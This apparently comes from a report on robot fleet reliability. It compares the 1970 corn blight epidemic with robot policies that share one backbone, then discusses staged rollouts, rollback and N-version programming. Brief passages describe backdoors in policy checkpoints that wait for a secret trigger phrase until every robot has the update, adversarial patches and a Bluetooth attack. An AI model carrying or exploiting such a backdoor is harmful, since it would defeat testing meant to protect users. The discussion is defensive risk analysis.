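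## What crop epidemics show about uniform populations

The southern corn leaf blight epidemic of 1970 is the most useful crop epidemic to compare with a robot fleet, because the plants that failed together came from many different hybrids that had one small component in common.

### A cheaper way to make hybrid seed

Hybrid corn seed comes from crossing two inbred lines. Each corn plant has male flowers in its tassel and female flowers on its ears, so a seed company that plants the two lines side by side has to stop one line from pollinating itself. For decades, workers did this by pulling off that line's tassels.

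In the 1960s, most corn seed companies switched to seed parents with Texas male-sterile cytoplasm. Cytoplasm is everything in a cell outside the nucleus. Plants with the Texas type produce no working pollen, so nobody has to remove their tassels. A seed gets its cytoplasm from the plant it grows on, not from the pollen, so the hybrid seed had the Texas type too. Pollen from the other parent could supply a gene that made the hybrid fertile, but this gene did not change the cytoplasm.

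Breeders knew of several kinds of male-sterile cytoplasm. According to Shike's *When the Corn Died*, they preferred the Texas type because it did not break down in hot weather. *The Corn Blight Problem*, by Bauer, estimates that it was in 85 to 90% of American corn by 1970. Like firms that all choose the same hiring algorithm, each company had a good reason to adopt it, but nobody was deciding how uniform the national crop should be.

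### How one fungus attacked many hybrids

Southern corn leaf blight is a fungal disease that had rarely done much damage in the United States before a new form of the fungus, race T, appeared. Race T makes a poison, T-toxin, that targets a protein called URF13, according to *Comparative Genome Structure, Secondary Metabolite, and Effector Coding Capacity across Cochliobolus Pathogens*. Plants with Texas cytoplasm make this protein in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and the toxin makes the mitochondria leak. Plants with normal cytoplasm do not make URF13, so they largely resist race T.

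The susceptibility was a side effect of the gene that breeders wanted. The National Research Council's *Managing Global Genetic Resources* (1993) explains that a single mitochondrial gene made the plants both male-sterile and vulnerable to the new race T. In the terms this report uses for robots, the gene was a hidden flaw and race T was its trigger.

In the spring of 1970 Art Hooker, a plant pathologist at the University of Illinois, warned that breeders used many inbred lines, so the hybrids varied, but their cytoplasm was "essentially uniform" (quoted in Shike). The variation among hybrids was also limited, since six inbred lines went into those grown on at least 71% of the country's corn land in 1969. But using many more lines would not have protected plants that all had Texas cytoplasm.

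Robot policies fine-tuned from one backbone are in a similar position, since a flaw in the backbone may remain in all of them. The comparison isn't exact, because crossing two lines of corn leaves the cytoplasm unchanged, whereas fine-tuning often changes the backbone's weights. These changes could help explain why one patch harmed some fine-tuned versions of the same model far more than others.

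A Wisconsin field trial shows how to test whether a shared component is responsible for a failure. In 1967 and 1968, a different fungus caused yellow leaf blight there, mostly in plants with Texas cytoplasm. Gayle Worf and Deane Arny planted inbreds that differed genetically only in their cytoplasm, and Worf recalls in the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Texas male-sterile cytoplasm Corn* (2025) that only those with the Texas type were susceptible. A robot maker could run a similar test by fine-tuning two backbones on the same recordings and giving both policies the same pictures of sunlit shelves. If only one policy failed, its backbone would be the likely cause.

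### Warnings before the epidemic

Worf presented these results to seed producers in the autumn of 1968 and suggested that they return to normal cytoplasm for vulnerable sites. He remembers the chief distributor of inbred seed standing up and asking, "Young man, do you know what you are saying?" Worf wrote this account about 50 years later, so the details may not be exact, but the trial was in print by 1970.

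An earlier warning came from the Philippines. According to *Corn Disease Panics Stock Market, U.S. President* (Doyle, 2001), a reprint of a 1985 book chapter, plant breeders there saw the southern blight fungus damaging hybrids with Texas cytoplasm in 1957 and reported it in 1962 and 1965. Hooker checked the claim in 1963 by comparing the same inbred lines with and without Texas cytoplasm, but he found no difference and did not publish the result. His fungus was not race T, so the test could not have revealed the weakness.

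Donald Duvick, a breeder at the seed company Pioneer, suggested in 1965 that the Philippine environment had weakened the plants. A robot maker would repeat these mistakes if a customer reported broken glasses and it investigated in a test kitchen without low sun, then blamed the customer's kitchen.

### The size of the loss

Race T spread through the southeastern states between late February and June 1970. Moist winds then carried its spores into the Midwestern Corn Belt, and by late August it had reached Minnesota and Ontario. In favourable weather, it could kill a susceptible plant in 10 to 14 days.

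*Reconsidering the Lessons Learned from the 1970 Southern Corn Leaf Blight Epidemic* (Balint-Kurti and Pataky, 2024) reports that the epidemic reduced the national crop by about 16%, a loss worth some $8 billion in today's money. *Southern Corn Leaf Blight* (Bruns, 2017) puts the loss at 15%, or $1 billion at the time. Shike's figure of 25% is much higher.

Drought probably caused some of this loss. The December estimate of 71.7 bushels an acre was about 14% below the July forecast of 83.1, and Bauer attributes the drop to blight combined with severe drought in some areas. The drought also limited the blight, because the fungus needs moisture to infect a leaf and the western Corn Belt was too dry for it.

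The 1970 corn blight hardly stands out on a long chart of American corn yields. *Blight is right* (2012), a blog post, describes a seminar where the speaker showed such a chart without dates, and nobody in the audience could find the blight year when asked. The drought of 1988 and the floods of 1993 cut yields by more. The post still concludes that the epidemic mattered, partly because national averages hide local losses. Doyle reports that some southern states lost more than half their corn, and Bauer describes fields where almost nothing survived.

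If all the losses fell on susceptible corn, that corn lost about 19% of its harvest on average (16% divided by 85%). So although 85% of the crop shared the flaw, most of the harvest survived. Much of the corn was too dry, or infected too late, to suffer badly. Similarly, every vehicle in the Waymo recalls had the defect, but very few had a recorded incident. A shared weakness limits how much damage is possible, and the actual damage depends on how widely and how early the trigger arrives.

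The country also had corn left over from earlier years, which together with other grains made up for much of the shortfall, so meat remained available and food prices rose only slightly. The biologist H. Garrison Wilkes, whom Doyle cites, thought the same failure would have been disastrous in Guatemala or Kenya, where people got half their calories from corn. When robot failures injure people, safe days elsewhere cannot make up for the injuries the way stored grain made up for lost corn.

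### Mistake or bad luck?

The National Academy of Sciences published the best-known report on the corn failure in 1972. The Academy blamed "a quirk in the technology" that had made the plants "as alike as identical twins" (quoted in Doyle), and warned that most other major crops were vulnerable in the same way. The report became the starting point for later policy on crop diversity.

Balint-Kurti and Pataky think later accounts have been unfair to the breeders. In their view, the epidemic was an unusual and unlucky consequence of a useful advance, and public researchers resolved it quickly. Textbooks often present it instead as a catastrophic error by people who did not understand the dangers of uniformity.

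The two accounts largely agree that uniform cytoplasm allowed one fungus to attack nearly the whole crop, and that no one could control the fungus's arrival. They differ on how much the breeders should have foreseen.

Hooker's comments support the more forgiving view. In almost every disease known at the time, genes in the nucleus determined whether a plant was resistant. He called the role of cytoplasm "most unusual" and thought that breeders had no reason to suspect it. This excuse is weaker after 1968, when the Wisconsin trial showed that the cytoplasm made plants susceptible to yellow leaf blight.

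Pure bad luck is also a less convincing explanation because two fungi had the same target. Condon, Elliott and colleagues (2018) note in *Clues to an Evolutionary Mystery* that the yellow leaf blight fungus makes its own toxin with the same specificity and appeared at about the same time as race T. They also found the genes for T-toxin in ancestral species, which suggests that the genes are ancient. If so, the toxin may have existed long before Texas cytoplasm was widely planted. Tens of millions of acres of susceptible corn would then have given any fungus that made the toxin a huge advantage.

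Although nobody could have listed URF13 as a risk in 1960, it was possible to know that most of the crop had the same cytoplasm. Similarly, a robot maker can't list the unknown flaws in a backbone, but it can find out how many of its robots depend on that backbone and treat the first sign of trouble as a possible problem in all of them.

### Why the epidemic ended so quickly

The epidemic lasted one year, largely because companies could produce unaffected seed in quantity. Male-sterile plants can't pollinate themselves, so breeders need a fertile version of the same line, with normal cytoplasm, to keep the line going. Companies therefore only had to return to the old method of pulling tassels. David Smith, one of Hooker's colleagues, said that the experiments that identified the problem also revealed the solution. If breeders had needed to find a new resistance gene and cross it into every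 line, recovery would probably have taken years.

Companies grew extra seed over the winter in places such as Hawaii, Mexico and Argentina, but there was still not enough resistant seed for 1971. Doyle says that by spring there was enough new resistant seed for about 23% of the crop. Shike puts it at about half, but includes seed that was only partly resistant. Farmers planted some new hybrids without the lengthy trials that companies normally ran. Some people paid two or three times the normal price for seed on a black market, and thieves hijacked at least one truckload.

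The distribution of the resistant seed also mattered. According to Bauer, growers planted relatively more of it in areas the blight had hit hard in 1970, such as Illinois and Indiana, and relatively more of the susceptible seed in areas that had escaped. By late August 1971, less than 20% of the acreage in the monitored part of the Corn Belt had moderate or severe blight, and the national yield that year set a record.

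It's hard to say how much of this success was due to the seed. Bauer considers the cool, dry weather from mid-July to mid-August the most important factor in the Corn Belt. *Kentucky Hybrid Corn Performance Test* (Poneleit and Evans, 1971) gives most of the credit in Kentucky to resistant seed and reports that plants with Texas cytoplasm still suffered severe damage there. Both accounts may be right about their own regions.

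NASA's *Corn Blight Watch Experiment Summary Report* (1974) gives average 1971 yields of 98 bushels an acre for fields with Texas cytoplasm, which made corn susceptible to the blight, and 113 for all fields. Most of this gap probably reflects where farmers planted the susceptible seed, often in drier or cooler states, rather than the blight itself. Susceptible fields without any visible infection also yielded only about 100 bushels.

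The same report shows that yield depended heavily on when the infection became severe. Fields with a severe infection by late July yielded 69 bushels an acre, compared with 114 for healthy fields. Fields that reached the same severity only in early September yielded 115, because the grain had nearly matured by then. Delaying a disease by a few weeks can therefore save most of the harvest.

For a fleet, the nearest equivalent of normal-cytoplasm seed is an older policy kept in reserve. It has to be free of the flaw and still work on the current robots. If every checkpoint the maker has released has the same flaw, going back to an earlier one doesn't remove it, just as switching to another hybrid with Texas cytoplasm doesn't remove a crop's susceptibility to the blight.

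### How mixtures slow disease

Farmers can also limit disease by planting a cultivar mixture, which is several varieties of the same crop grown together in one field. This works in three ways.

The first is dilution. A spore that lands on a resistant plant is wasted, so the disease has fewer plants to spread to. Suppose each diseased spot causes R new ones per generation in a fully susceptible field. If only a share f of the plants is susceptible and spores land at random, each spot causes about fR new ones. After n generations, one original spot has led to

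(fR)ⁿ

spots in the latest generation. With R = 4 and five generations, that is 1,024 spots in a fully susceptible field but only 32 if half the plants are resistant. The saving is so large because it compounds. Every spore that fails to infect a plant also removes all the infections that would have followed from it. If only a quarter of the plants are susceptible, fR is 1 and the disease doesn't grow at all.

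Resistant plants also act as barriers, because their leaves catch spores that would otherwise have blown on to a susceptible neighbour.

The third mechanism is induced resistance. When a plant is exposed to a strain of fungus that can't infect it, its defences switch on, and for a while it may also resist strains that would normally infect it.

All three depend on the varieties having different resistances. A mixture of twenty hybrids with Texas cytoplasm would have had an f of 1, and race T would have spread through it as it would through a single variety. The National Research Council describes the American chestnut as a genetically varied species that a single fungus virtually destroyed because the trees all shared the susceptibility. It adds that such cases are unusual, and that crops are more often vulnerable because widely planted, closely related varieties depend on the same resistance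 gene.

Mixing also does not guarantee protection when conditions favour the disease. In 1971 some Midwestern farmers received blends that were supposed to be half resistant and half susceptible. Doyle quotes one who complained in June that he could not find the half without blight. His batch may have been badly mixed, and resistant plants can also show some spots.

### What the experiments found

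Zhu and colleagues published the most famous trial of mixed planting in 2000. Farmers in Yunnan, China, planted rows of a valuable but susceptible rice among rows of more resistant hybrids. In the mixtures, the susceptible varieties had 94% less severe rice blast, a fungal disease, and yielded 89% more than when grown alone. That yield gain was for the susceptible rice, not the whole field. Gibson and Nguyen (2020), in *Does genetic diversity protect host populations from parasites?*, summarise the effect on disease more cautiously, reporting half the damage, twice the yield of a desirable cultivar and no further need for fungicides.

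Results are not usually this good. Gibson and Nguyen combined 102 studies of genetic diversity and disease in hosts ranging from wheat to water fleas. They counted fungi and other pathogens as parasites.

| Kind of study | Studies | Effect of greater diversity on parasitism | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crop experiments | 55 | About 50% less | 42% to 58% less |
| Experiments on other organisms | 25 | About 20% less | 1% to 31% less |
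| Surveys of natural populations | 22 | No consistent relationship | Correlation between −0.21 and 0.15 |

The figure for crops comes from counting each experiment separately. When Gibson and Nguyen weighted each study equally instead, the reduction was about 42%. Both figures are well below the 97% in the worked example above. Real spores often land on the plant they came from or on a neighbour of the same variety, and some blow in from other fields.

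Gibson and Nguyen call the crop result a best case. In 54 of the 55 crop studies, researchers already knew which varieties were resistant and could use that knowledge to choose a mixture. In 22 of the 25 experiments on other organisms, researchers increased genetic diversity without knowing whether this would add any variation in resistance. This difference in prior knowledge may explain much of the gap between 50% and 20%, though the two groups also differ in other ways, since few of the other experiments used plants.

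A fleet operator who buys policies from four companies without checking where each one fails will get policies that differ in many ways, but they may all respond to low sun in the same way.

Some surveys of natural populations found less disease in more diverse populations, while others found more. Gibson and Nguyen suggest that a long history of disease can itself make a population more diverse, because when a parasite mostly attacks the most common type of host, rare types do better and spread. Comparisons between robot fleets could mislead in the same way. An operator might adopt several policies because its robots had failed badly, and its fleet would then look both more varied and more dangerous than others.

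Mixtures improve yields much less than they reduce disease. In reviews cited by Gibson and Nguyen, the average gain is 2 to 4%, and more where disease is common. A gain this small is consistent with a large reduction in disease. If disease takes 6% of the harvest in an average year, halving that loss raises the harvest from 94% to 97% of its potential, a gain of about 3%. Most of the benefit comes in years with heavy disease, so a farmer who judged mixtures after two or three good seasons would probably think them hardly worth the trouble.

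### How far the comparison applies to robots

The corn epidemic is good evidence that a population can look varied and still fail through one shared component. It also shows that ordinary trials can miss the weakness for years if the trigger is absent. Neither point depends on biology, so both apply to policies with a common backbone.

However, most flaws in a policy do not spread from robot to robot. When a household robot in Lyon drops a glass, the robot next door is no more likely to drop one. Mixing policies therefore does not slow the spread of these flaws, as mixing crop varieties can slow a disease. The table compares the corn example above with a case in which 1,000 robots across the fleet meet the conditions that trigger a flaw in one policy.

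| Share of the population with the weakness | Diseased spots after five generations | Robots that fail |
|---|---|---|
| All | 1,024 | 1,000 |
| Half | 32 | 500 |
| A quarter | 1 | 250 |

Making half the population resistant prevents 97% of the damage from the disease, but only half of the damage in the robot fleet. As with the fleet divided among four policies, even that benefit disappears if the other policies are just as likely to have flaws.

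Much of the 50% reduction in crop experiments comes from slowing the spread of disease, a benefit that is absent when a flaw does not spread, so the figure should not be taken as an estimate of how much mixed policies would help a fleet. It could be too high for robots, or too low for a particular trigger if two policies happened to have no flaws in common. Only tests of actual policies can show how much mixing them would help.

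The comparison is closer when something passes between robots. If the attack on Unitree's humanoids spread over Bluetooth as the researcher described, robots with different Bluetooth software would act like resistant plants, and even a modest share of them could stop it. A different policy wouldn't help, since the policy plays no part in that attack. Mistakes that spread through shared training recordings are harder to stop, because two policies with different architectures could both learn the same mistake from a recording of a badly placed glass.

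An attacker who adapts also resembles a pathogen. A new resistance gene favors fungal strains that can infect the plant despite it, and in a uniform crop the fungus has only one type of plant to overcome. Farmers replace many varieties after only a few years, partly because of disease. Researchers who rebuilt a patch to target a repaired policy did deliberately what a fungus does through mutation and selection. A person can search faster than a fungus evolves and can target the most widely used policy. A rare policy might therefore attract fewer attacks, as rare types of host sometimes do, but nobody seems to have tested this for robots.

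The biggest advantage of robots over corn is that they can be repaired faster. A farmer who planted susceptible seed in April 1970 could not replace it in July. Hooker and his colleagues isolated race T in September 1969, but there was not enough resistant seed for the whole country until 1972. Waymo updated its fleet for freeway construction zones in two weeks, although the update did not end the problem.

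Software also spreads flaws faster than seed does. Texas cytoplasm took years to reach most of the crop, which gave the Philippine breeders and the Wisconsin researchers time to notice a problem, though few people listened. The first known incident came about a week after Waymo widely deployed the software release that led to its school-bus recall. A robot maker that wants a warning before the whole fleet has a new checkpoint must deliberately slow the release.

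## What staged rollout catches and what it misses

In a staged rollout, the maker gives a new checkpoint to a small part of the fleet first, and to the rest only if nothing goes wrong. This works well against flaws that cause trouble often or at a steady rate, but is much less effective against a flaw whose trigger has not occurred yet. It also delays checkpoints that fix flaws, as well as those that introduce them.

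### From simulation to the whole fleet

Suppose the maker of the household robot has trained a checkpoint that handles heavy pans better. Engineers can first replay recordings from earlier robots, feeding the old camera pictures to the new policy and comparing its commands with the old policy's. The light and clutter in the pictures are real, but if the new policy commands the arm to move left, the next picture still shows the arm where the old policy put it. A simulator moves the arm as commanded, but it shows glare on a shelf only if someone has programmed glare.

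Waymo tests each candidate release in simulated conflicts that other road users start, for instance by cutting in. It compares the results with a benchmark, such as a model of an attentive, unimpaired human driver, according to *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), by Favarò, Schnelle and other Waymo staff. *Collision Avoidance Testing of the Waymo Automated Driving System* (2022) describes how engineers also check the simulator by running the same software on a test track and comparing the results.

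Next, the maker can run the new policy in shadow mode, where each robot computes both policies' commands but sends only the old policy's commands to the motors. The robot records when the two disagree, such as when the new policy would have opened the gripper two seconds earlier. This puts nobody at risk and can cover thousands of kitchens. But as in a replay, the new policy's commands don't affect what happens next, so the test misses errors that build up over a whole task.

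Then a first group of robots, say 1,000 out of a million, lets the new policy take control. The maker should write down its stop conditions beforehand, so that nobody can explain away bad results. One condition might be any injury, and another might be a set number of broken glasses. If robots normally break one glass per 1,000 robot-days, the group will break about 14 in two weeks. A rule that stops the rollout at 22 would wrongly stop about 3% of harmless updates and catch about 90% of updates that double the breakage rate. Robots that keep the old checkpoint during the same two weeks make a fairer comparison than last month's records, because a holiday with extra washing-up would affect both groups.

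If no stop condition applies, the maker widens the release in steps. At Waymo, a Safety Board approves each release together with a plan for phasing it in, a cap on the fleet's total mileage and a share of that mileage for each city. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* (2025) says the company applies its readiness review to safety-relevant software updates as well as to new areas and vehicles. Waymo sets its targets before each evaluation, and Favarò and colleagues report that single events have blocked or restricted releases. They don't publish the targets, so outsiders can't judge how strict the targets are.

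Tesla can widen a release quickly. An update to its driver-assistance software for older cars first appeared on 21 July 2026, and two days later about 18% of eligible cars in the United States and Canada had it, according to EVANNEX's *Tesla FSD v14 Lite finally goes wide release*. The figure is approximate because it comes from independent tracking services. Two days is long enough to notice cars braking for no reason, but not to notice a flaw that occurs once a year in each car.

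### Choosing the first group

A flaw that appears only with one type of camera can't show up in a group of robots that all have another type. The maker therefore needs to list the climates, kinds of home and hardware versions in its fleet, and draw some robots at random from each combination.

A single city is a poor first group even if it has plenty of robots. Favarò and colleagues point out that Waymo may approve the same range of rainfall everywhere, while actual rainfall differs between cities. They treat the division of mileage between cities as a way to control risk. But if Waymo allows fewer miles in a city whose weather it understands less well, it also learns about that weather more slowly.

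Early results from volunteers can also mislead. Tesla owners can choose between "Advanced", which brings updates sooner, and "Standard", which waits until others have installed them, according to *Software Updates*, a page of Tesla's owner's manual. In 2025, Tesla released version 14 of Full Self-Driving first to an early access group of influencers and YouTubers. About two weeks later, a version of it had reached roughly 0.4% of the Tesla fleet, according to Tesla Oracle's *General Tesla owners start getting the FSD v14.1.3 (2025.32.8.15) update*.

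Enthusiasts who volunteer to test a driving update may watch the road more closely than other drivers and take over before a mistake becomes an accident, which would make the update look too safe. They may also seek out difficult junctions to film, which would make it look too dangerous. Volunteers for a household robot update might forgive a broken glass and not report it. Waymo can avoid this problem because it owns its cars and can choose which ones get an update first. A company that sells robots could invite a random sample of owners instead of relying on volunteers.

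### What two quiet weeks prove

Suppose the first group has no serious failures in its two weeks. If each robot has a probability p of a serious failure on any day, independently of the others, the chance of seeing none in n robot-days is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e⁻ⁿᵖ, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So after n robot-days without a failure, the 95% upper bound on the daily rate is about

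3/n

Statisticians call this the rule of three. Drug researchers use it for side effects that never appeared in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* dates its first discussion in the medical literature to 1975.

If a thousand robots run for 14 days without a failure, those 14,000 robot-days put an upper bound of about 0.00021 on failures per robot-day. Across a million robots, that bound allows about 214 failures a day, though the true rate could be zero. To lower the bound to one failure a day across the fleet, the maker needs 3 million robot-days without a failure, or 300 days with 10,000 robots. By then it will probably have trained several newer checkpoints, and the count of robot-days starts again for each one.

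Widening in steps avoids much of this problem. In the table, each stage lasts 14 days and has no failures.

| Robots in the stage | Total robot-days by its end | Upper bound on daily rate | Failures a day this permits in the next stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 14,000 | 0.00021 | 2.1 in 10,000 robots |
| 10,000 | 154,000 | 0.000019 | 1.9 in 100,000 robots |
| 100,000 | 1,554,000 | 0.0000019 | 1.9 in 1,000,000 robots |

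After six weeks, the maker can release the checkpoint to all one million robots with an upper bound of about two failures a day instead of 214. Each stage collects ten times as much experience as the one before, so the permitted number of failures hardly changes as the rollout grows.

The same schedule limits the damage from the hidden flaw in the earlier example, which each robot triggers about once in 270 years. The first group has an 87% chance of not triggering it. On average, the fifth incident would come about three and a half days into the third stage, when 100,000 robots have the flaw instead of a million. If stopping the incidents takes another 14 days, the expected total is about 19, compared with 145 if every robot had received the update at once. This assumes the maker pauses the rollout and can tell these incidents apart from ordinary breakages.

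The rule also applies to subgroups, but the bound is looser. If the 1,000 robots are divided equally among ten climates, two weeks without a failure give an upper bound of 0.0021 on the failure rate in each climate.

Adding robots to the first rollout group doesn't help catch failures caused by weather they all share. If the light on one day in 100 makes every robot in a city fail, a first group there has an 87% chance of encountering no such day in two weeks, whether it has ten robots or 10,000. Fourteen days without such a failure rule out only failures that occur more often than about one day in five.

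The rate can also change after the test. Waymo finished its construction-zone update on 29 June 2026, and the closed-lane entries that Carscoops reports from the November recall all date from 1 October or later. If there were none before that, about 360,000 vehicle-days passed without one, and the rule of three gives an upper bound on the rate of one entry per 120,000 vehicle-days. The 11 entries by 9 November amount to about one per 16,000 vehicle-days. Perhaps the roadworks were different, the cars drove on freeways more, or a later release changed their behaviour.

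Finally, a report of zero failures means little if nobody looked for them properly. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* advises researchers to ask how thoroughly a trial searched for side effects, how many patients took part and for how long. A robot maker that counts only glasses broken during a task will miss one that falls an hour after the robot leaves it hanging over the edge of a shelf.

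### Near misses and simulated tests

Near misses provide evidence sooner because they are more common than accidents. Suppose the household robot has 100 near misses for every serious accident. If the first group has no near misses in 14,000 robot-days, the upper bound on the serious accident rate falls to about 0.0000021 per robot-day, or about two accidents a day across a million robots. If it counted only serious accidents, the maker would need 1.4 million accident-free robot-days to reach the same bound.

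However, the ratio of 100 comes from the old policy. If a new policy makes the robots move faster, more of their near misses may become accidents. Some flaws cause no near misses, as when a phrase in an advertisement makes a robot drop a pan.

Waymo's predicted collision rate combines real collisions and near collisions with simulations of what could have happened. For instance, if a test driver braked, engineers could simulate what the car would have done otherwise. The result depends on a model of how other road users would have reacted. Tesla's *Article 39*, a safety dashboard that supports the company's application for European approval, also gives rates of surrogate events, which stand in for collisions. It separates these rates by road type and by whether the software or the driver was in control, and acknowledges limits in adjusting for other differences in exposure.

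Counting collisions and near collisions misses some flaws. Waymo's school-bus flaw, for example, caused no collisions. Waymo also checks traffic-rule violations, improper stops and stranded cars against separate targets. The release with the school-bus flaw came out three months after Favarò and colleagues described these checks, so it presumably went through them, but they did not catch the flaw.

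A simulator can test the policy on a million sunlit shelves in an afternoon, but engineers must first think to test sunlight, and success on every shelf would show only that the policy can handle the simulator's version of it. Waymo may judge how many dangerous scenarios it has yet to think of by looking at how often it discovers new ones. A falling rate is encouraging, though it could also mean that the cars have kept driving in the same places.

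### The CrowdStrike update of July 2024

On 19 July 2024, a faulty update from the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Microsoft estimated the number at 8.5 million, less than 1% of all Windows machines (Doan and Day, 2024, *The worst IT catastrophe ever hit less than 1% of all Microsoft*).

CrowdStrike released new versions of its protective program, which it calls a sensor, first to its own computers, then to early adopters and then to everyone else. Customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. But the small content files that defined the suspicious behaviour the sensor looked for did not go through the same stages, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). A customer that had chosen to stay on an older sensor could still receive the faulty file if the version was 7.11 or later.

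The underlying flaw had been in the sensor since February. CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) explains that version 7.11 defined a new type of rule with 21 inputs, while the code supplied only 20. This was harmless as long as no rule checked the 21st input. The company's tests and the first rules it released, in March and April, used a wildcard for that input, which accepts any value. One of the two new rules released on 19 July required a specific value, so the sensor tried to read an input that did not exist, and Windows crashed.

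Staging failed to reveal the flaw in the sensor because nothing triggered it for nearly five months. Sending the July file to a small group first would almost certainly have exposed the problem before millions of machines had the file, because a computer that loaded it crashed as soon as the sensor next applied the new rule.

CrowdStrike withdrew the file after 78 minutes. It then corrected the number of inputs, added tests for each one, and began releasing content files in stages. A new file now goes to a small test group and then to progressively larger groups, with a wait at each stage to collect data. Customers can also choose when and where to install these files.

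A robot maker could make the same mistake by rolling out new policy checkpoints in stages but changing the cloud planner, the maps or the safety limits for every robot at once. Any file or setting that can change what the robots do needs its own staged rollout.

### Triggers that wait until every robot has the update

If the maker starts its six-week rollout in June, every robot will have the new checkpoint before the low winter sun shines on a glass shelf. A longer rollout would help, but it would have to last a year to cover every season.

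The school-bus release shows how easily a flaw can get through the early stages of a rollout. The first known incident came only after Waymo had deployed the release widely, and the company hasn't said how many cars had it before then. If a tenth of the fleet had run it for 26 days, the later rate of one citation per 13,000 vehicle-days would predict about 0.6 citations, and the chance of seeing none would have been slightly better than even. Close monitoring could have improved the chance of catching the flaw by revealing violations that led to no citation.

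Flooded roads are rarer still. NHTSA's recall report covers driving systems produced from March 2022 onwards, but the only event it lists happened in April 2026. A rollout of reasonable length would probably not have included a flood on a fast road.

An attacker who plants a backdoor can wait to trigger it until every robot has the checkpoint. If the backdoor responds only to a secret phrase that nobody says during the rollout, even 3 million robot-days without a failure put no bound on the later failure rate, because the rule of three applies only when future conditions resemble those of the test. The maker has to rely instead on protecting the checkpoint from tampering or on a safeguard that works whatever the policy does.

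The maker could also keep a tenth of its robots on the old checkpoint after the rollout ends. This would protect those robots from flaws introduced by the update, but not from flaws that both checkpoints learned from the same recordings.

### When caution delays a repair

Slow rollouts also leave known flaws in place. Waymo's software for gates and chains took 49 days to reach the whole fleet, from 7 November to 26 December 2024, and the last collision that NHTSA lists happened on 11 December. For the school-bus flaw, Waymo decided on 30 October 2025 to release a repair outside its normal schedule, but still installed it in steps. The last citation came three days before installation finished on 17 November. It is not public in either case whether the car involved still lacked the update.

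The worked example gives a rough estimate of the harm from delaying a repair. Suppose a million robots have the hidden flaw, which causes ten incidents a day, and the maker has a checkpoint that repairs it. The six-week schedule would allow about 400 incidents that an immediate release would prevent. Even if the repair introduced a new flaw of the same kind, staging would prevent only about 126 incidents (145 − 19), so it would still do more harm than good.

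Staging mainly protects against much worse flaws. If the new checkpoint made each robot fail once in 1,000 days, an immediate release would cause about 14,000 incidents during a 14-day delay, compared with about 19 if the rollout stopped at the first group. The six-week rollout is worthwhile if the chance of such a flaw is above about 3%, assuming all incidents are equally serious.

The maker can often avoid this choice by keeping robots away from the trigger while it tests the repair. Waymo kept its limits on freeway driving until the construction-zone software had started to reach its cars, so a cautious rollout left fewer of them exposed. The household robot could leave glasses on the counter for six weeks. This works only when the maker knows the trigger and the robots can skip the task. Any legally required approval for an update adds to the delay.

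### Going back to an earlier checkpoint

If a rollout goes wrong, rolling back to the previous checkpoint is usually the quickest remedy. Each robot can store that checkpoint locally and switch back on command. But the old checkpoint may not work with a gripper, planner or camera setting that has changed since, so the maker has to keep testing it on current robots. CrowdStrike's planned improvements after the 2024 crash included rollback tests.

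Rollback also requires an old checkpoint without the flaw. Of the four Waymo recall filings described earlier, only the one on school buses makes clear that earlier releases lacked the flaw, which first appeared with the August release. Waymo still repaired the software instead of returning to an earlier release. The other three filings cover driving systems going back to March 2022 and identify no earlier release without the flaw.

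A rollback also brings back the old policy's problems. In the earlier example, the update improved ordinary tasks but made the robots worse at working at sunlit shelves. Rolling it back would save some glasses but increase total failures.

Owners may be unable to restore an earlier version themselves. Tesla's manual says that reverting to a previous version is impossible, though the company could presumably send the old weights in a new update. The robot must still work well enough to receive them. CrowdStrike withdrew its faulty file, which protected computers that had not yet downloaded it but did not restart those that had crashed. Ten days later, about 99% of its Windows sensors were online again. A robot can avoid some of this trouble by automatically starting from the old checkpoint if the new one fails to load.

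Restoring the earlier weights does not undo harm the robots have already caused, such as a broken glass or a burned hand. Some damage may happen after the rollback, because a glass that a robot left over the edge of a table can fall the next day. The flawed policy's recordings also remain in the maker's dataset, so engineers have to remove them before training the next checkpoint.

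## Whether different policies fail on different inputs

A staged rollout can't remove a flaw that every checkpoint has had from the start. An operator could instead run several policies, so that only some of its robots fail at a sunlit shelf. This works only if the policies fail on different inputs, an assumption made in the earlier example of four policies. Researchers have tested that assumption on ordinary software since the 1980s, and a few recent studies allow a rough check on VLAs.

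### Twenty-seven versions of one program

N-version programming is a way of making software more reliable. N teams write the same program separately, and a computer runs all the versions and uses the answer that most of them give. If each of three versions fails on one input in 1,000 and they fail independently, two or more will fail together on about three inputs in a million.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports a test of whether separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification without working together. The program had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on the same million inputs. Individual versions were very reliable, but on 1,255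 inputs more than one version failed, which is substantially more than if the failures had been independent.

*Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) examined the mistakes behind these joint failures. Sometimes programmers had made the same logical error. In other cases, different errors caused failures on the same unusual inputs, because those inputs were awkward to handle in several parts of the program. Brilliant and colleagues concluded that minor differences in how programmers work, such as using different programming languages, would probably not prevent many shared failures.

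Some supporters of N-version programming criticised the experiment. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that critics had misdescribed their work, which examined only whether versions fail independently. Extra versions can still be worth having when their failures are correlated, as in the beta-factor example.

### Why some inputs defeat many versions

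Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already worked out how programmers who never meet can produce programs that fail together. Let t(x) be the probability that a randomly chosen version fails on input x. On that one input, two separately chosen versions fail independently, so both fail with probability t(x)². The probability that both fail on a random input is the average of this over all inputs, which equals

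(mean of t)² + variance of t

If failures were independent, two versions would fail together with a probability equal to the squared mean. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so two versions fail together more often than this whenever some inputs are harder than others.

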